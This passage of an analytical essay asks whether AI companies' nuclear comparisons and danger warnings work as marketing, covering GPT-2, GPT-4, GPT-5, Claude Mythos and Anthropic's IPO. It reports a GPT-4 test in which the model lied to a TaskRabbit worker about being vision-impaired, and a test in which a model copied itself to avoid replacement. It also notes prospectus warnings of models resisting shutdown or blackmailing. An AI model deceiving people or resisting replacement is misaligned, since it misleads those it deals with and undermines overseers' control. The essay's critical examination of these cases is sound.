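Bhidé also tried ChatGPT in December 2022, while writing a book, and found that checking its answers took more time than using it saved. The complaint was fair at the time but is weak evidence about the models of 2026. His historical argument is less dated because it concerns how quickly people adopt an invention, which depends on budgets, habits and law as much as on the invention itself.

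The best reply to him comes from the history of the bomb. Hatz notes that several researchers compare present-day AI with the years between the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 and the first atomic test in 1945. Physicists knew then that a bomb was possible in theory, and one of them, Leo Szilárd, urged his colleagues to keep their research secret to prevent a catastrophe. No nuclear weapon existed for most of those seven years, so a sceptic who judged nuclear physics by its products would have dismissed Szilárd. On this view, a warning about AI is a claim about what the research leads to, so the mediocrity of a current chatbot doesn't refute it.

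Szilárd turned out to be right, but many other people who forecast disaster were wrong. James Lewis, in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, treats fear of AI as the latest in a long line of false alarms, after those about famine, overpopulation and oil. He thinks nuclear weapons are the only technology that could cause an existential catastrophe, and that a long series of films made after 1945 taught the public to see uncontrolled science as a threat to humanity. One of his examples is weak. He contrasts a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions with the seven million who died of Covid-19, but that figure counts only reported deaths, and the World Health Organization estimated almost 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. Past false alarms are a reason to ask for evidence, but they don't show that the next alarm is false.

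In a February 2024 essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which appears on the website of Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) as *Today's AI Threat*, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack compare AI to nuclear winter. They think it is misleading to equate AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. Nuclear winter is the global cooling that could follow when smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, and its effects would spread through food and other systems in ways that are hard to predict. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack see AI already setting off similar disruptions through disinformation, polarisation and fake media. They also warn that all-or-nothing thinking contributed to some of the worst moments of the nuclear arms race.

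This is a good correction to talk of a single terrible day, but much less of an objection to the extinction statement of May 2023, which doesn't specify how quickly the harm would come. Nuclear winter could also kill more people than the explosions that caused it, so the essay's comparison is milder only in that the harm comes more slowly.

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that even one old and crude nuclear weapon changes how other states treat its owner, whereas the military value of AI rises gradually as the systems improve. They allow that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might be different because whoever built it first could gain a lasting advantage, but they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. The disagreement is largely about which AI the speaker means. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever said explicitly in *Governance of superintelligence* that they meant future systems.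 But when an executive discusses superintelligence and next month's product in the same conversation, the audience may attribute the power of superintelligence to the product.

### What would count as a measurement

The physicists at the Trinity test could express the power of their bomb as a quantity of TNT, but AI has no comparable unit. *Superintelligence Strategy* comes closest to proposing one when it likens the computing power behind a model to the amount of fissile material in a weapon, which influences the size of the explosion. It cites a correlation of over 95 per cent between computing power and performance on standard benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks). However, benchmarks do not measure damage, and a model may score very well on them and still be no use to an attacker.

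Heidy Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, has a more basic complaint about such numbers. She has worked on safety audits for nuclear power plants, according to Oeko-Institut's *Beyond artificial safety*. In 2026 she appeared on *The AI Safety Circus*, a Computer Says Kill podcast episode that accuses AI companies of reducing the established field of safety engineering to a set of "safety benchmarks". According to the episode, the resulting statistics are marketing, and they mean nothing at best and show that language models are unsafe at worst.

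Her background suggests a comparison with the reactor rather than the bomb. Nuclear regulation puts the burden of proof on the operator. Hatz describes a proposal to apply the same rule, known as affirmative safety, to AI. Developers would have to show in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold. Comparing a product to a weapon would not meet that standard. An executive who took the nuclear analogy seriously would have to accept obligations much more demanding than issuing a warning.

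The reply to Khlaaf is that tests can still provide evidence of danger, even when they are poor evidence of safety. Showing that a model is safe requires ruling out every way it might fail, but one clear success under realistic conditions is enough to show that it can do something harmful. That makes it possible to check some of the companies' warnings against what their models did.

### GPT-2, the model that stayed in the laboratory

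In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text, but released only a much smaller version. The company said it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news stories, impersonate others and automate spam or abuse. Dario Amodei, who then led research at OpenAI, co-wrote the paper describing the model. Seven years later he was running the company that withheld Claude Mythos.

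OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, and the complete model in November 2019. The company's follow-up found that readers considered the model's writing credible and that extremists could adapt it to produce propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Altman has since decided the fears were misplaced. In *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, published in The Straits Times, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson writes that nothing happened after the release "beyond stirring greater intrigue into what OpenAI was building".

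OpenAI did overrate the danger of GPT-2 in 2019, and of the four episodes, this one best supports critics who think the warnings exaggerate what the products can do. But OpenAI was warning about fake text and spam, which is a much smaller claim than a comparison to the bomb. The warning was also more accurate about later models, which made fake text easy to produce, and the problem is now familiar. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who is sceptical about machines having a will of their own, told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that one of her two big concerns about AI was that people use it to create fake information.

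### GPT-4 and the hired worker

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, a document describing a model's training, failures and risks. One story in the card soon became famous. To get past a captcha, a visual puzzle that websites use to block bots, the model contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it was a person with a vision impairment. The worker then solved the puzzle.

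In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, Amanda Gefter compares the story with the transcripts of the Alignment Research Center, the organisation that ran the test. The researchers had told the model that its task was to hire a person. They told it that it already had a TaskRabbit account, had it use a false name, "Mary Brown", and gave it a credit card. They communicated with the worker on its behalf, and when it lost track of the job they reminded it that it couldn't solve captchas but that the worker could. The system card mentioned none of this help, according to Gefter, who thinks companies volunteer such stories because they are "the best advertising money can't buy". (Her own article needed a correction in April 2026, because its first version misdescribed how the humans had guided the model.)

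Because of these omissions, the card's readers could easily conclude that GPT-4 had thought of hiring a human, found the website and carried out the plan alone. On those points the story exaggerated the model's independence. Gefter grants that the model came up with the lie, but she finds this unremarkable, because language models produce likely text and a vision impairment is a likely reason to need help with a captcha. That may well explain how the lie came about, but it was still a lie to the person who received it, and a model that produces convincing excuses this way would still be useful to a swindler.

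The system card also reported that early versions of GPT-4 were ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources without human help. A company that wanted only to frighten people would have had little reason to publish that finding. It spread much less widely than the captcha story, which the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on two television programmes and in *The New York Times* as proof that AI could manipulate people.

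Gefter found a similar gap in a talk Geoffrey Hinton gave in London in July 2025. Hinton described a chatbot that learnt it was about to be replaced and copied itself to another server, which he took to mean that it did not want to be shut down. In the transcripts from Apollo Research, a testing organisation, a human had instructed the model to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and told it that nothing else mattered. The test materials also explained how it might make the copy. Hinton told Gefter that he had relied on a paragraph in an Anthropic system card. He defended the conclusion on other grounds, arguing that any sufficiently intelligent system will work out that it must survive to finish the tasks people give it. Mitchell replied that human intelligence doesn't work like that, since a person sent to fetch coffee doesn't first try to gather all the world's resources.

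Harari and Hinton were not selling a chatbot when they told these stories. They took an account from a company's own document, left out the test conditions or never saw them, and passed on a more frightening version. This is criti-hype in Vinsel's original sense, where people outside the companies add some of the exaggeration when they retell what the companies said.

In Gefter's article, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo says that a machine that truly cared about its survival would sometimes refuse to work to protect itself. Such a machine would be a less useful product, since a robot might, for example, refuse to go to Mars. This complicates the marketing reading, because warnings about a model with a will of its own make it sound powerful only to people who haven't considered that it might refuse to do what they bought it for.

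### GPT-5 and the Manhattan Project

In a podcast interview in July 2025, Altman both recalled the Manhattan Project scientists and previewed GPT-5. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, and Altman introduced it as something like talking to an expert with a doctorate in any subject.

Many users were disappointed. Some thought the improvement on earlier models was small, and others were upset that OpenAI had removed GPT-4o, an older model they found friendlier. These complaints contrasted with the talk of Los Alamos on the podcast. The company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, and Altman admitted that it had mishandled parts of the launch.

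The reception is not a very good test of Altman's remark, though. He was comparing AI development in general with the Manhattan Project, and he did not say that GPT-5 was a weapon. We can also learn little about a chatbot's abilities from complaints about its personality. The claims in OpenAI's system card were more cautious than Altman's. The company treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as highly capable in biology and chemistry, which meant adding safeguards, but called this a precaution and acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

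Altman made a solemn historical comparison alongside a preview of a product, and listeners could reasonably connect the two. GPT-5 was a letdown compared with the mood he created. But he made hardly any specific claims about its dangers that could be checked, which is a fault in the warning as well as a defence of it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's warning of April 2026 was much easier to check because it concerned a particular skill. The company announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find serious flaws in a wide range of operating systems, browsers and other programs. Some were zero-day vulnerabilities, which the software's makers don't know about and so have had no time to fix. According to Olson, the few organisations with access included Apple and Amazon. Anthropic said it was working with technology firms, in a programme called Project Glasswing, to repair important software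 before others could exploit it.

Olson found the evidence unsettling, but noted that outsiders could hardly judge whether Anthropic was scaremongering without insight into the model. She was more sceptical of Amodei's January claim that AI might eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In a survey of 6,000 executives in the United States and Europe, published in March 2026, 90 per cent of businesses reported no effect of AI on employment over the previous three years. The survey gave Amodei's prediction little support, but it doesn't refute it, because his deadline has not passed.

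Critics of the Mythos announcement looked first at Anthropic's figures. In one of the company's tests, models tried to turn bugs in the Firefox browser into working attacks. The previous model, Opus 4.6, succeeded about 1 per cent of the time and Mythos 72 per cent. But the test environment lacked some of the browser's important defences, and nearly all of Mythos's successes depended on two bugs that Firefox's developers have since fixed. Anthropic also reported that without those two bugs, Mythos's rate of full success fell to 4.4 per cent. A reader who sees only the 72 per cent figure will think that Mythos can break into a browser on most attempts, which the test did not show.

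Another worry was false positives, where a tool reports flaws that do not exist. Somebody has to check every report, so if a model finds ten real problems among a thousand false ones, the checking may take defenders more time than the model saves them. Readers can therefore learn little about a tool's usefulness from the number of vulnerabilities in an announcement unless they also know how many of its reports were false.

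Some outside researchers also reported that much smaller models, which anyone can download, found many of the same vulnerabilities. If so, Mythos was less exceptional than Anthropic implied, and withholding it gave the public less protection. The strength of this objection depends on what the researchers told the smaller models, because recognising a mistake in a short passage of code is much easier than searching an entire operating system for one that may not be there. But critics who use the finding against Anthropic also have to accept that, to the extent that the vulnerabilities were serious, dangerous abilities are already more widespread than the withheld release implied.

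The most useful evidence came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models and has none to sell. It gave Mythos Preview a 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, which no earlier model had completed. Mythos completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version later did so in 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to say how much better the newer version was. If the two were equally capable, a difference at least this large would appear by chance over a third of the time. It matters more that a model finished at all, since an attacker who can try again needs only one success.

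A simulated network is also easier to attack than a real one if nobody is watching for intruders and shutting them out. The result shows that Mythos could complete a long and complicated attack, but not how it would fare against a bank with a good security team. Even so, an independent body confirmed the kind of ability that Anthropic had warned about. Incidents from June 2026 onwards added evidence from outside the laboratory.

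On this evidence, Mythos is not comparable to a nuclear weapon. Intruders in a network can cause enormous expense and, in a hospital, deaths, but the tests showed nothing close to the destruction of a city. They also showed that a company can announce that it is withholding a model with what Olson describes as a slick video and blog post, and still tell the truth about what the model can do. People who had learnt from GPT-2 to treat every withheld release as a stunt would have been mostly wrong about Mythos.

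### Do warnings make AI look more capable?

Even an accurate warning could lead the public to overrate a product, and people who see the comparison as marketing usually assume that it does. An experiment could test this assumption directly by measuring whether a company's warning raises people's opinion of what its product can do, but nobody seems to have published one in 2025 or 2026.

The nearest study is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as by saying that a model "thinks", affects readers' views of AI. Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited participants in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research, and asked them about AI before and after they read a packet of articles. The human terms made little or no difference. The researchers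 also gave one group a different packet, called "Doomsday", to see whether a single reading session could change anyone's mind at all. It contained excerpts from three published articles on the catastrophic risks of AI, including a sentence suggesting that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons".

After excluding people who failed a reading test, the researchers had 97 participants in this group. They reported the results as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For example, a factor of 10 in favour of a change means the data are ten times as likely if opinions shifted as if they stayed the same.

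| Opinion | Result after the Doomsday packet | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect on society | Less positive | About 147,000 in favour of a change |
| Whether testing can make AI safe | Less confident | About 37 in favour of a change |
| Whether AI will match or replace human workers, six questions combined | Little or no shift | About 7 in favour of no change |

The last row is the closest to measuring views of capability. It combines answers about whether AI will equal human doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, whether participants would prefer an AI to a human in those jobs, and whether AI will replace human experts and human contact. Reading about nuclear-scale danger made people like AI less but didn't convince them that it would do more of people's work. On its face, this counts against the marketing reading, at least for the general public.

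The evidence is thin, however. Results were inconclusive for the questions about ability alone, which asked whether AI would be as good as doctors or teachers. A person can think AI would be powerful as a weapon or a hacker without expecting it to teach children. The questions about losing control of AI were also inconclusive, which is surprising after participants had spent up to an hour reading about catastrophe. Hou and colleagues compared the group only with its own earlier answers, so they can't rule out that some participants guessed what the researchers wanted. For some topics, including safety testing, they also asked different questions before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, so participants may have reacted partly to the change of questions.

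Other research on persuasion offers the marketing reading some indirect support. Olson cites studies going back to the 1940s that found people are more persuasive when they admit the weaknesses of their case, especially to educated or sceptical audiences. An executive who volunteers that his product worries him may therefore seem more honest, which may lead people to believe his other claims. But admitting a weakness normally means admitting that the product is worse than it could be. "It might destroy civilisation" is an unusual sort of weakness, so admitting it may not affect an audience in the same way. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* used headlines about catastrophic risk in an experiment, but it was designed to test whether they distract people from other problems.

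None of these studies involved investors or corporate buyers, whose opinions matter most to a frontier lab's finances. Hou's participants were members of the public who read general articles and had no product to assess or budget to spend. A direct test would give investors or corporate buyers the same description of a model, with and without a warning from its maker, then ask what they thought it could do and how much they would pay for it.

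## Does talk of danger bring in money?

People who say that talk of danger brings in money cannot cite a direct test of the claim. They rely on an argument about how investors and corporate buyers think, and on what those buyers paid after executives warned them of the danger.

The argument is that when an executive warns that AI could kill everyone, listeners infer that it must be immensely powerful. They then reason that anything so powerful could do much of the world's paid work, which would make its market far bigger than the market for ordinary software. A company with a fair chance of winning such a market can be worth hundreds of billions of dollars even while it loses money.

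Something can be dangerous without being powerful, like asbestos. Even a technology powerful enough to transform the economy can earn its makers little if several firms sell much the same thing and undercut one another on price.

### A promise in place of revenue

*AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024), a report for the AI Now Institute, describes how OpenAI raised money before it had anything to sell. It begins in the spring of 2019, when the journalist Connie Loizos asked Altman at a public event how the company would make money. Altman said he had no idea. OpenAI had never had revenue, but it had made investors a "soft promise" that once it built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. In Merchant's account, OpenAI began by talking about safe AI and moved on to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work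 as well as people. He calls this a hype-led business model, in which a company markets AGI while it ships more ordinary commercial software. The AI Now Institute has since also described claims about AGI's effects on society as central to AI companies' pitch for investment.

This is good evidence that a promise of enormous power can attract capital before there is a product. It is weaker evidence that talk of danger can, because Altman's answer to Loizos didn't mention any danger. An executive who wants investors to believe AGI is coming can say so directly, while a warning only implies it. Anyone who thinks warnings bring in money has to explain why they would attract investment that the direct claim would not.

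The promise also matters less once a company has customers. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 1,300 per cent more than a year earlier, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). But investors were still paying mostly for the future, so beliefs about how powerful AI will become still matter a great deal to the share price. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a detailed commentary on the company's share prospectus, puts Anthropic's revenue over the year to September at $35 billion. The initial public offering (IPO), the company's first sale of shares to the public, valued it in November at around $1.5 trillion, about 43 times that revenue.

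A warning might attract extra attention. Companies have long built up expectations for products that frightened nobody. *Ask Me Anything* (2026), a study of how ChatGPT got hyped, cites earlier research on this, covering iPhone presentations and promotional videos of air taxis. Some scholars of promotion argue that AI companies also spread dread, which they call "doomsday hype", and that such strong feelings have helped the present boom last longer than earlier ones. That may well explain the amount of coverage, but their argument is about emotion, and they don't measure how much money it brings in.

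In 1996 the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack found that warning labels made people more interested in watching violent television programmes. The finding has limited relevance to AI. A viewer who ignores the label risks an unpleasant evening, and the violence is part of what the programme offers, whereas a company that subscribes to an AI service does not want the catastrophe its maker describes. The experiment may help explain why people tried a chatbot that executives called frightening, but it does very little to explain why a pension fund would buy shares.

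### Selling care as well as power

Warnings about danger can also advertise a company's caution. Amodei has told Fortune that putting safety first assures corporate buyers that Anthropic's models are less risky than competitors' models (Gioino, 2026, *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*). Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports his similar argument that businesses want models they can easily control and understand. The State of AI, a newsletter, says that talk of existential risk set Anthropic's products apart for years and cost the company very little.

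This mechanism differs from the three-step one. A firm that sells locks can talk about burglary without its customers thinking that the locks are dangerous. Similarly, the danger belongs to AI in general, and Anthropic offers a version that it has handled more carefully. Altman made much the same accusation when he joked about selling shelters from one's own bomb.

However, the evidence that this works comes largely from Amodei, who has an interest in saying that responsible behavior is profitable. It also doesn't separate reliability from the prevention of catastrophe. A bank may prefer a model that follows instructions and keeps data private without having any view about human extinction. Anthropic could probably advertise reliability to the bank without mentioning extinction.

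The warnings also help to explain why a safety-minded company needs so much capital. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes Anthropic's belief that it cannot lead on safety through theory alone and must build advanced models to study them. On that view, the greater the danger, the more money a careful company should raise. Anthropic applied the same reasoning to its share sale, which it presented as a step towards reducing the risks of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This could persuade investors who already worry about the technology, but others would need another reason to buy.

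### What the largest companies said

Most heads of the largest technology companies played down the danger of AI, though they would have had good reason to stress it if warnings reliably brought in money. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, asked whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI showing up. Andy Jassy, Bezos's successor, wrote to Amazon's shareholders in April 2024 about AI's astounding benefits and didn't mention extinction, although a letter to shareholders is an obvious place to say whatever raises the share price.

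There were exceptions. Sundar Pichai of Google said in a 2023 television interview that humanity might at some point lose control of AI, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the extinction statement that year. But by late 2024 Musk was the only serving head of a very large technology company who had said outright that AI could wipe out humanity.

Investors can evidently believe that AI will be enormous even when a company's chief executive isn't afraid of it. The most useful case is Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that companies use to train large AI models, so its investors were also betting on the technology's power. In a *New Yorker* profile in November 2023, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that AI was no different from how microwaves work and that he had never worried about it. In the two years after ChatGPT came out, the company's value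 rose from about $420 billion to $3.4 trillion.

However, Nvidia had chips to sell, and Microsoft and Amazon had other large businesses. A young company with little revenue may have more use for a dramatic story about the future than a large one, which may worry more about alarming regulators. The comparison shows that companies can raise money without talking about danger, but such talk may still help those that try it.

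The same limit applies to a comparison among AI developers. Meta, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek have not made extinction part of their public message, and some defenders of the labs argue that every developer would have done so if it sold products. The theory doesn't require this, because firms in one market often choose different pitches, and a reputation for caution is worth more to Anthropic if its rivals don't have one. Google and Amazon also each held shares in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the price of its public offering, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so they could have gained from Amodei's warnings without repeating them.

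### A pitch that the public dislikes

The economist Noah Smith thinks the warnings are bad salesmanship. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (Smith, 2026), he imagines a salesman for a "Cursed Microwave" that cooks food perfectly, leaves the whole family unable to work and has a 2 to 25 per cent chance of destroying the human race. The range comes from Altman, who once put the risk of extinction at about 2 per cent, and Amodei, who has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent.

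Smith criticizes the prediction that AI will make workers obsolete, which he calls a huge own goal, more strongly than the talk of extinction. He sees some sense in telling people that a product could kill them if the labs then add that careful companies and good regulation make this less likely. But he thinks people don't believe extinction warnings because they have seen such things in films, so he would prefer that the labs talk about terrorism. If he is right, the first step of the marketing argument is doubtful, since people who don't believe a warning won't infer from it that the product is powerful.

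Gioino cites three surveys from 2026 that suggest AI is unpopular in the United States. Nearly half of adults under 30 told Gallup that AI does more harm than good, up sharply from the year before. Most Americans told the Pew Research Center that AI is advancing too fast, and only a small minority expected its overall effect over the next two decades to be positive. In a Quinnipiac poll, more than three-quarters of respondents said they trust AI only rarely or sometimes.

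Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* blames the public's dislike of AI on executives, who told people for years that AI might replace them or worse and now seem baffled that people believed them. Amodei disagrees, and has written that people dislike AI because the industry has not yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases. The polls can't settle this because they don't separate the effect of warnings from that of lost jobs, fake videos or the hacking incidents of 2026. Participants in the experiment with the "Doomsday" reading packet thought less well of AI afterwards, which gives the critics some support.

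Other industries that carry a risk of death have kept it out of their advertising. Gioino describes research by the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flying, large bodies of water or maintenance work, in case readers thought of a crash. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) imagines Ford publishing a slick report about how its pickup trucks might burst into flames. He calls the AI companies' real warnings "doom trolling", and argues that if the companies don't believe them, they are spreading anxiety to enrich a few large stockholders. But Ford's stockholders would lose a fortune if the company published such a report, so Newport needs to explain why Anthropic's would gain.

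The explanation may be that subscribing to an AI service doesn't increase a customer's own risk of extinction. Somebody who buys a dangerous truck or flies on an unsafe airline is much more likely to die than somebody who doesn't, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill subscribers and non-subscribers alike. Fear of extinction therefore gives people a reason to want regulation, but hardly any reason to cancel a subscription. This would explain Gioino's observation about the Quinnipiac poll that trust in AI is low while its use keeps climbing.

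*Anthropic Files Its S-1* points out that the company's bonds and shares would perform identically if AI killed everyone. A 10 per cent chance of extinction reduces the expected return on every investment by the same proportion, so it gives investors no reason to prefer a supermarket's shares to Anthropic's. But if AI is as powerful as the warning implies, Anthropic in particular would benefit. This is a better argument for reading the warnings as marketing than any appeal to the thrill of danger, because it explains why a warning that would ruin a car maker might not harm an AI company.

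This argument holds only for catastrophes that harm everyone. A smaller disaster, such as a model breaking into a hospital's computers, would bring lawsuits, lost customers and new laws, which would hurt the company responsible much more than an unrelated business such as a supermarket. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) quotes Trevor Noren, an investment researcher who was worried about this. For him the immediate question was how the models' misbehaviour would affect the company's ability to grow.

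### Warnings beside funding rounds

If talk of danger were deliberate advertising, it ought to peak when a company needs money. Defenders of the labs point out that Amodei published his most optimistic essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in October 2024, when Anthropic was raising funds. The essay, which imagines AI doubling the human lifespan, was partly a response to his reputation as a "doomer", which suggests that he saw that reputation as a problem.

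Altman's tone also became less alarming over time, which doesn't fit the theory well. In 2015 he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. In September 2024, when OpenAI was far larger and needed far more capital, he published an essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" that didn't mention extinction. A critic might answer that he had needed the fear to get started and could now do without it.

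These are two cases, and someone arguing the opposite could find others. The table sets prominent statements by the two companies beside their finances. Besides the sources already named, its figures come from Obsolete's *Anthropic Faces Potentially “Business-Ending” Copyright Lawsuit* (valuations in early and mid-2025), Big Technology's 2025 article *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (revenue for the same months), Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Amodei's September 2025 estimate) and Bloomberg Law's 2026 article *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (the last private funding round). Annualised revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

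| Date | Statement | Money at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI withholds GPT-2 | No revenue, and that spring no plan for any (Merchant) |
| October 2024 | Amodei publishes *Machines of Loving Grace*, an optimistic essay | Anthropic is raising funds; investors value it at $61.5 billion in March 2025 (Obsolete) |
| Mid-2025 | Amodei warns that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | Annualised revenue rises from $1.4 billion in March to nearly $4.5 billion in July (Big Technology); talks in July at a possible valuation above $100 billion (Obsolete) |
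| September 2025 | Amodei gives a 25 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome (Mint) | By early December a funding round values Anthropic at $300 billion (Semafor) |
| January 2026 | Amodei compares chip sales to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea | The month after reports of the $300 billion round |
| April 2026 | Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview | In late May it raises $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Bloomberg Law) |
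| June 2026 | Anthropic publishes *When AI builds itself*, on AI that improves itself beyond human control (Newport) | On 1 June it files confidential papers for a share sale (Bloomberg Law) |
| September 2026 | Amodei calls for a coordinated slowdown | A draft prospectus circulates; Anthropic seeks a valuation of $2 trillion (Los Angeles Times) |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus, public since October, warns of existential risks | It sells shares at $83 each, a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (The Tech Portal) |

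The timing of the warnings in the table is weak evidence for the critics. Nearly every warning came close to a large fundraising, but between March 2025 and November 2026 Anthropic was never more than about three months away from a funding round, talks about one or its stock-market listing. Any date Amodei chose in that period would have been near a fundraising. The optimistic essay of 2024 also came out near one.

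As evidence, the valuations have the same defect, since each one in the table up to September 2026 is higher than the last. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on how Anthropic loosened its safety commitments from 2024 onwards, observes that every step happened at a higher valuation, but the same is true of almost anything the company did in those years, such as hiring.

Better models could also explain why revenue and warnings rise together, even if neither affects the other. A more capable model brings in more customers and gives a worried executive more to worry about. Amodei explains his own warnings this way, telling Big Technology that as powerful systems came closer, he had "wanted to say those things more forcefully". The Los Angeles Times attributes Anthropic's rise past OpenAI to the release of its programming tool Claude Code, which people bought because it writes software.

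A fair test would compare everything executives said in the weeks before a funding round, including optimistic statements, with everything they said in other weeks. It would also need a company that sometimes goes a year or two without raising money, which Anthropic has not done for some time.

### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Anthropic's prospectus, known in the United States as a Form S-1, is the only document so far in which a frontier lab has had to describe the danger and sell shares at the same time. Anthropic published it on 26 October 2026, and the company's shares began trading on 19 November. OpenAI filed confidentially in June, but according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*, it does not plan to list until 2027. SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business, listed in June, but its investors were also buying into rockets and satellites.

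Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO prospectus to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It wrote that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models might "resist shutdown" or resort to blackmail to keep themselves running. It also warned that criminals could use the models to develop weapons or attack computer networks, and that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover the losses from a catastrophe. SpaceX's section on risks took up 38 of more than 250 pages, according to Boston 25 News.

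The State of AI had predicted that the prospectus would be a real test, because Anthropic had faced few consequences for talking about existential risk and would now be doing so in a document that its officers and directors sign. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over false or misleading statements in such documents. This mostly discourages companies from understating danger. An investor who loses money can complain that the company hid a danger or made light of it, but will find it much harder to complain that the company warned too much.

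BioAge Labs, a drug company, warned buyers of its shares that its weight-loss drug might have "atypical" side effects. About nine weeks after going public, it reported that some patients in a trial had raised liver enzymes, and it abandoned the drug. Investors sued because the company had not warned them of that particular effect. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in October 2025, partly because BioAge had neither discussed the condition nor played down a known risk of it, according to A&O Shearman's *Northern District Of California Grants Motion To Dismiss Putative Class Action* (2025). Companies therefore have good legal reasons to list every danger they can think of and to avoid playing any of them down. Anthropic's mention of existential risk is weak evidence that the company believes in that risk, and weaker evidence that it thought the mention would sell shares.

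The wording is more informative than the page count. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* complains that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, played the danger down "quite a lot" and tried to sound as normal as possible, although newspapers treated the warnings as astonishing. By contrast, Hubinger, a member of Anthropic's staff, had written weeks earlier that people there "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. If its managers thought that vivid talk of extinction raised the share price, they passed up their best opportunity to use it. However, lawyers may have insisted on dull language, and investors had already heard the vivid version elsewhere.

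Anthropic also told investors that a "significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if another company's model were to blame. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that Anthropic's legal duty to weigh the good of humanity against profit could make some investors value its shares less.

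In one respect, the prospectus fits the critics' argument well. Anthropic warned that models which help to build their successors might pass on hidden flaws, and might improve faster than the company could test them. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, this self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals without it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril* also found the company repeatedly describing a path to success that runs through its dangers. Investors don't have to infer power from danger, because Anthropic describes one capability as both the hazard and the source of profit. The historian Margaret O'Mara told the newspaper that this is new, since companies that went public in the dotcom boom of the 1990s could promise "big, safe growth". Those companies raised plenty of money too,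 so a company can attract investors without talk of danger.

Prospective buyers lowered their estimates of Anthropic's value in the weeks before the sale, for reasons that had little to do with the warnings. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), they thought in early October that the company might be worth up to $2 trillion, and by then newspapers had already reported the draft's passages on existential risk. They lowered their estimates to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after Anthropic briefed them on its finances, and again when technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. Talk of extinction had evidently not put them off. It is harder to tell whether it had ever made them pay more, because they had been hearing it for years and the $2 trillion estimate would already have included any effect.

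## Does the comparison make the companies partners of the state?

Governments are another audience for the bomb comparison. They buy AI, regulate it and decide which countries may have the best chips, and critics say the comparison helps the companies in all three roles. Some argue that a technology as decisive as the bomb seems to need a national effort, so the state will fund and protect whoever builds it. Others accuse the companies of regulatory capture, arguing that a technology as dangerous as the bomb seems to need licences, and that only the largest companies could meet the conditions.

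The two arguments are hard to reconcile, because a state that thinks it is in an arms race wants its companies to move quickly, while a licensing authority makes them wait. A company might still hope to receive public money while licensing rules slow its rivals.

### A national effort

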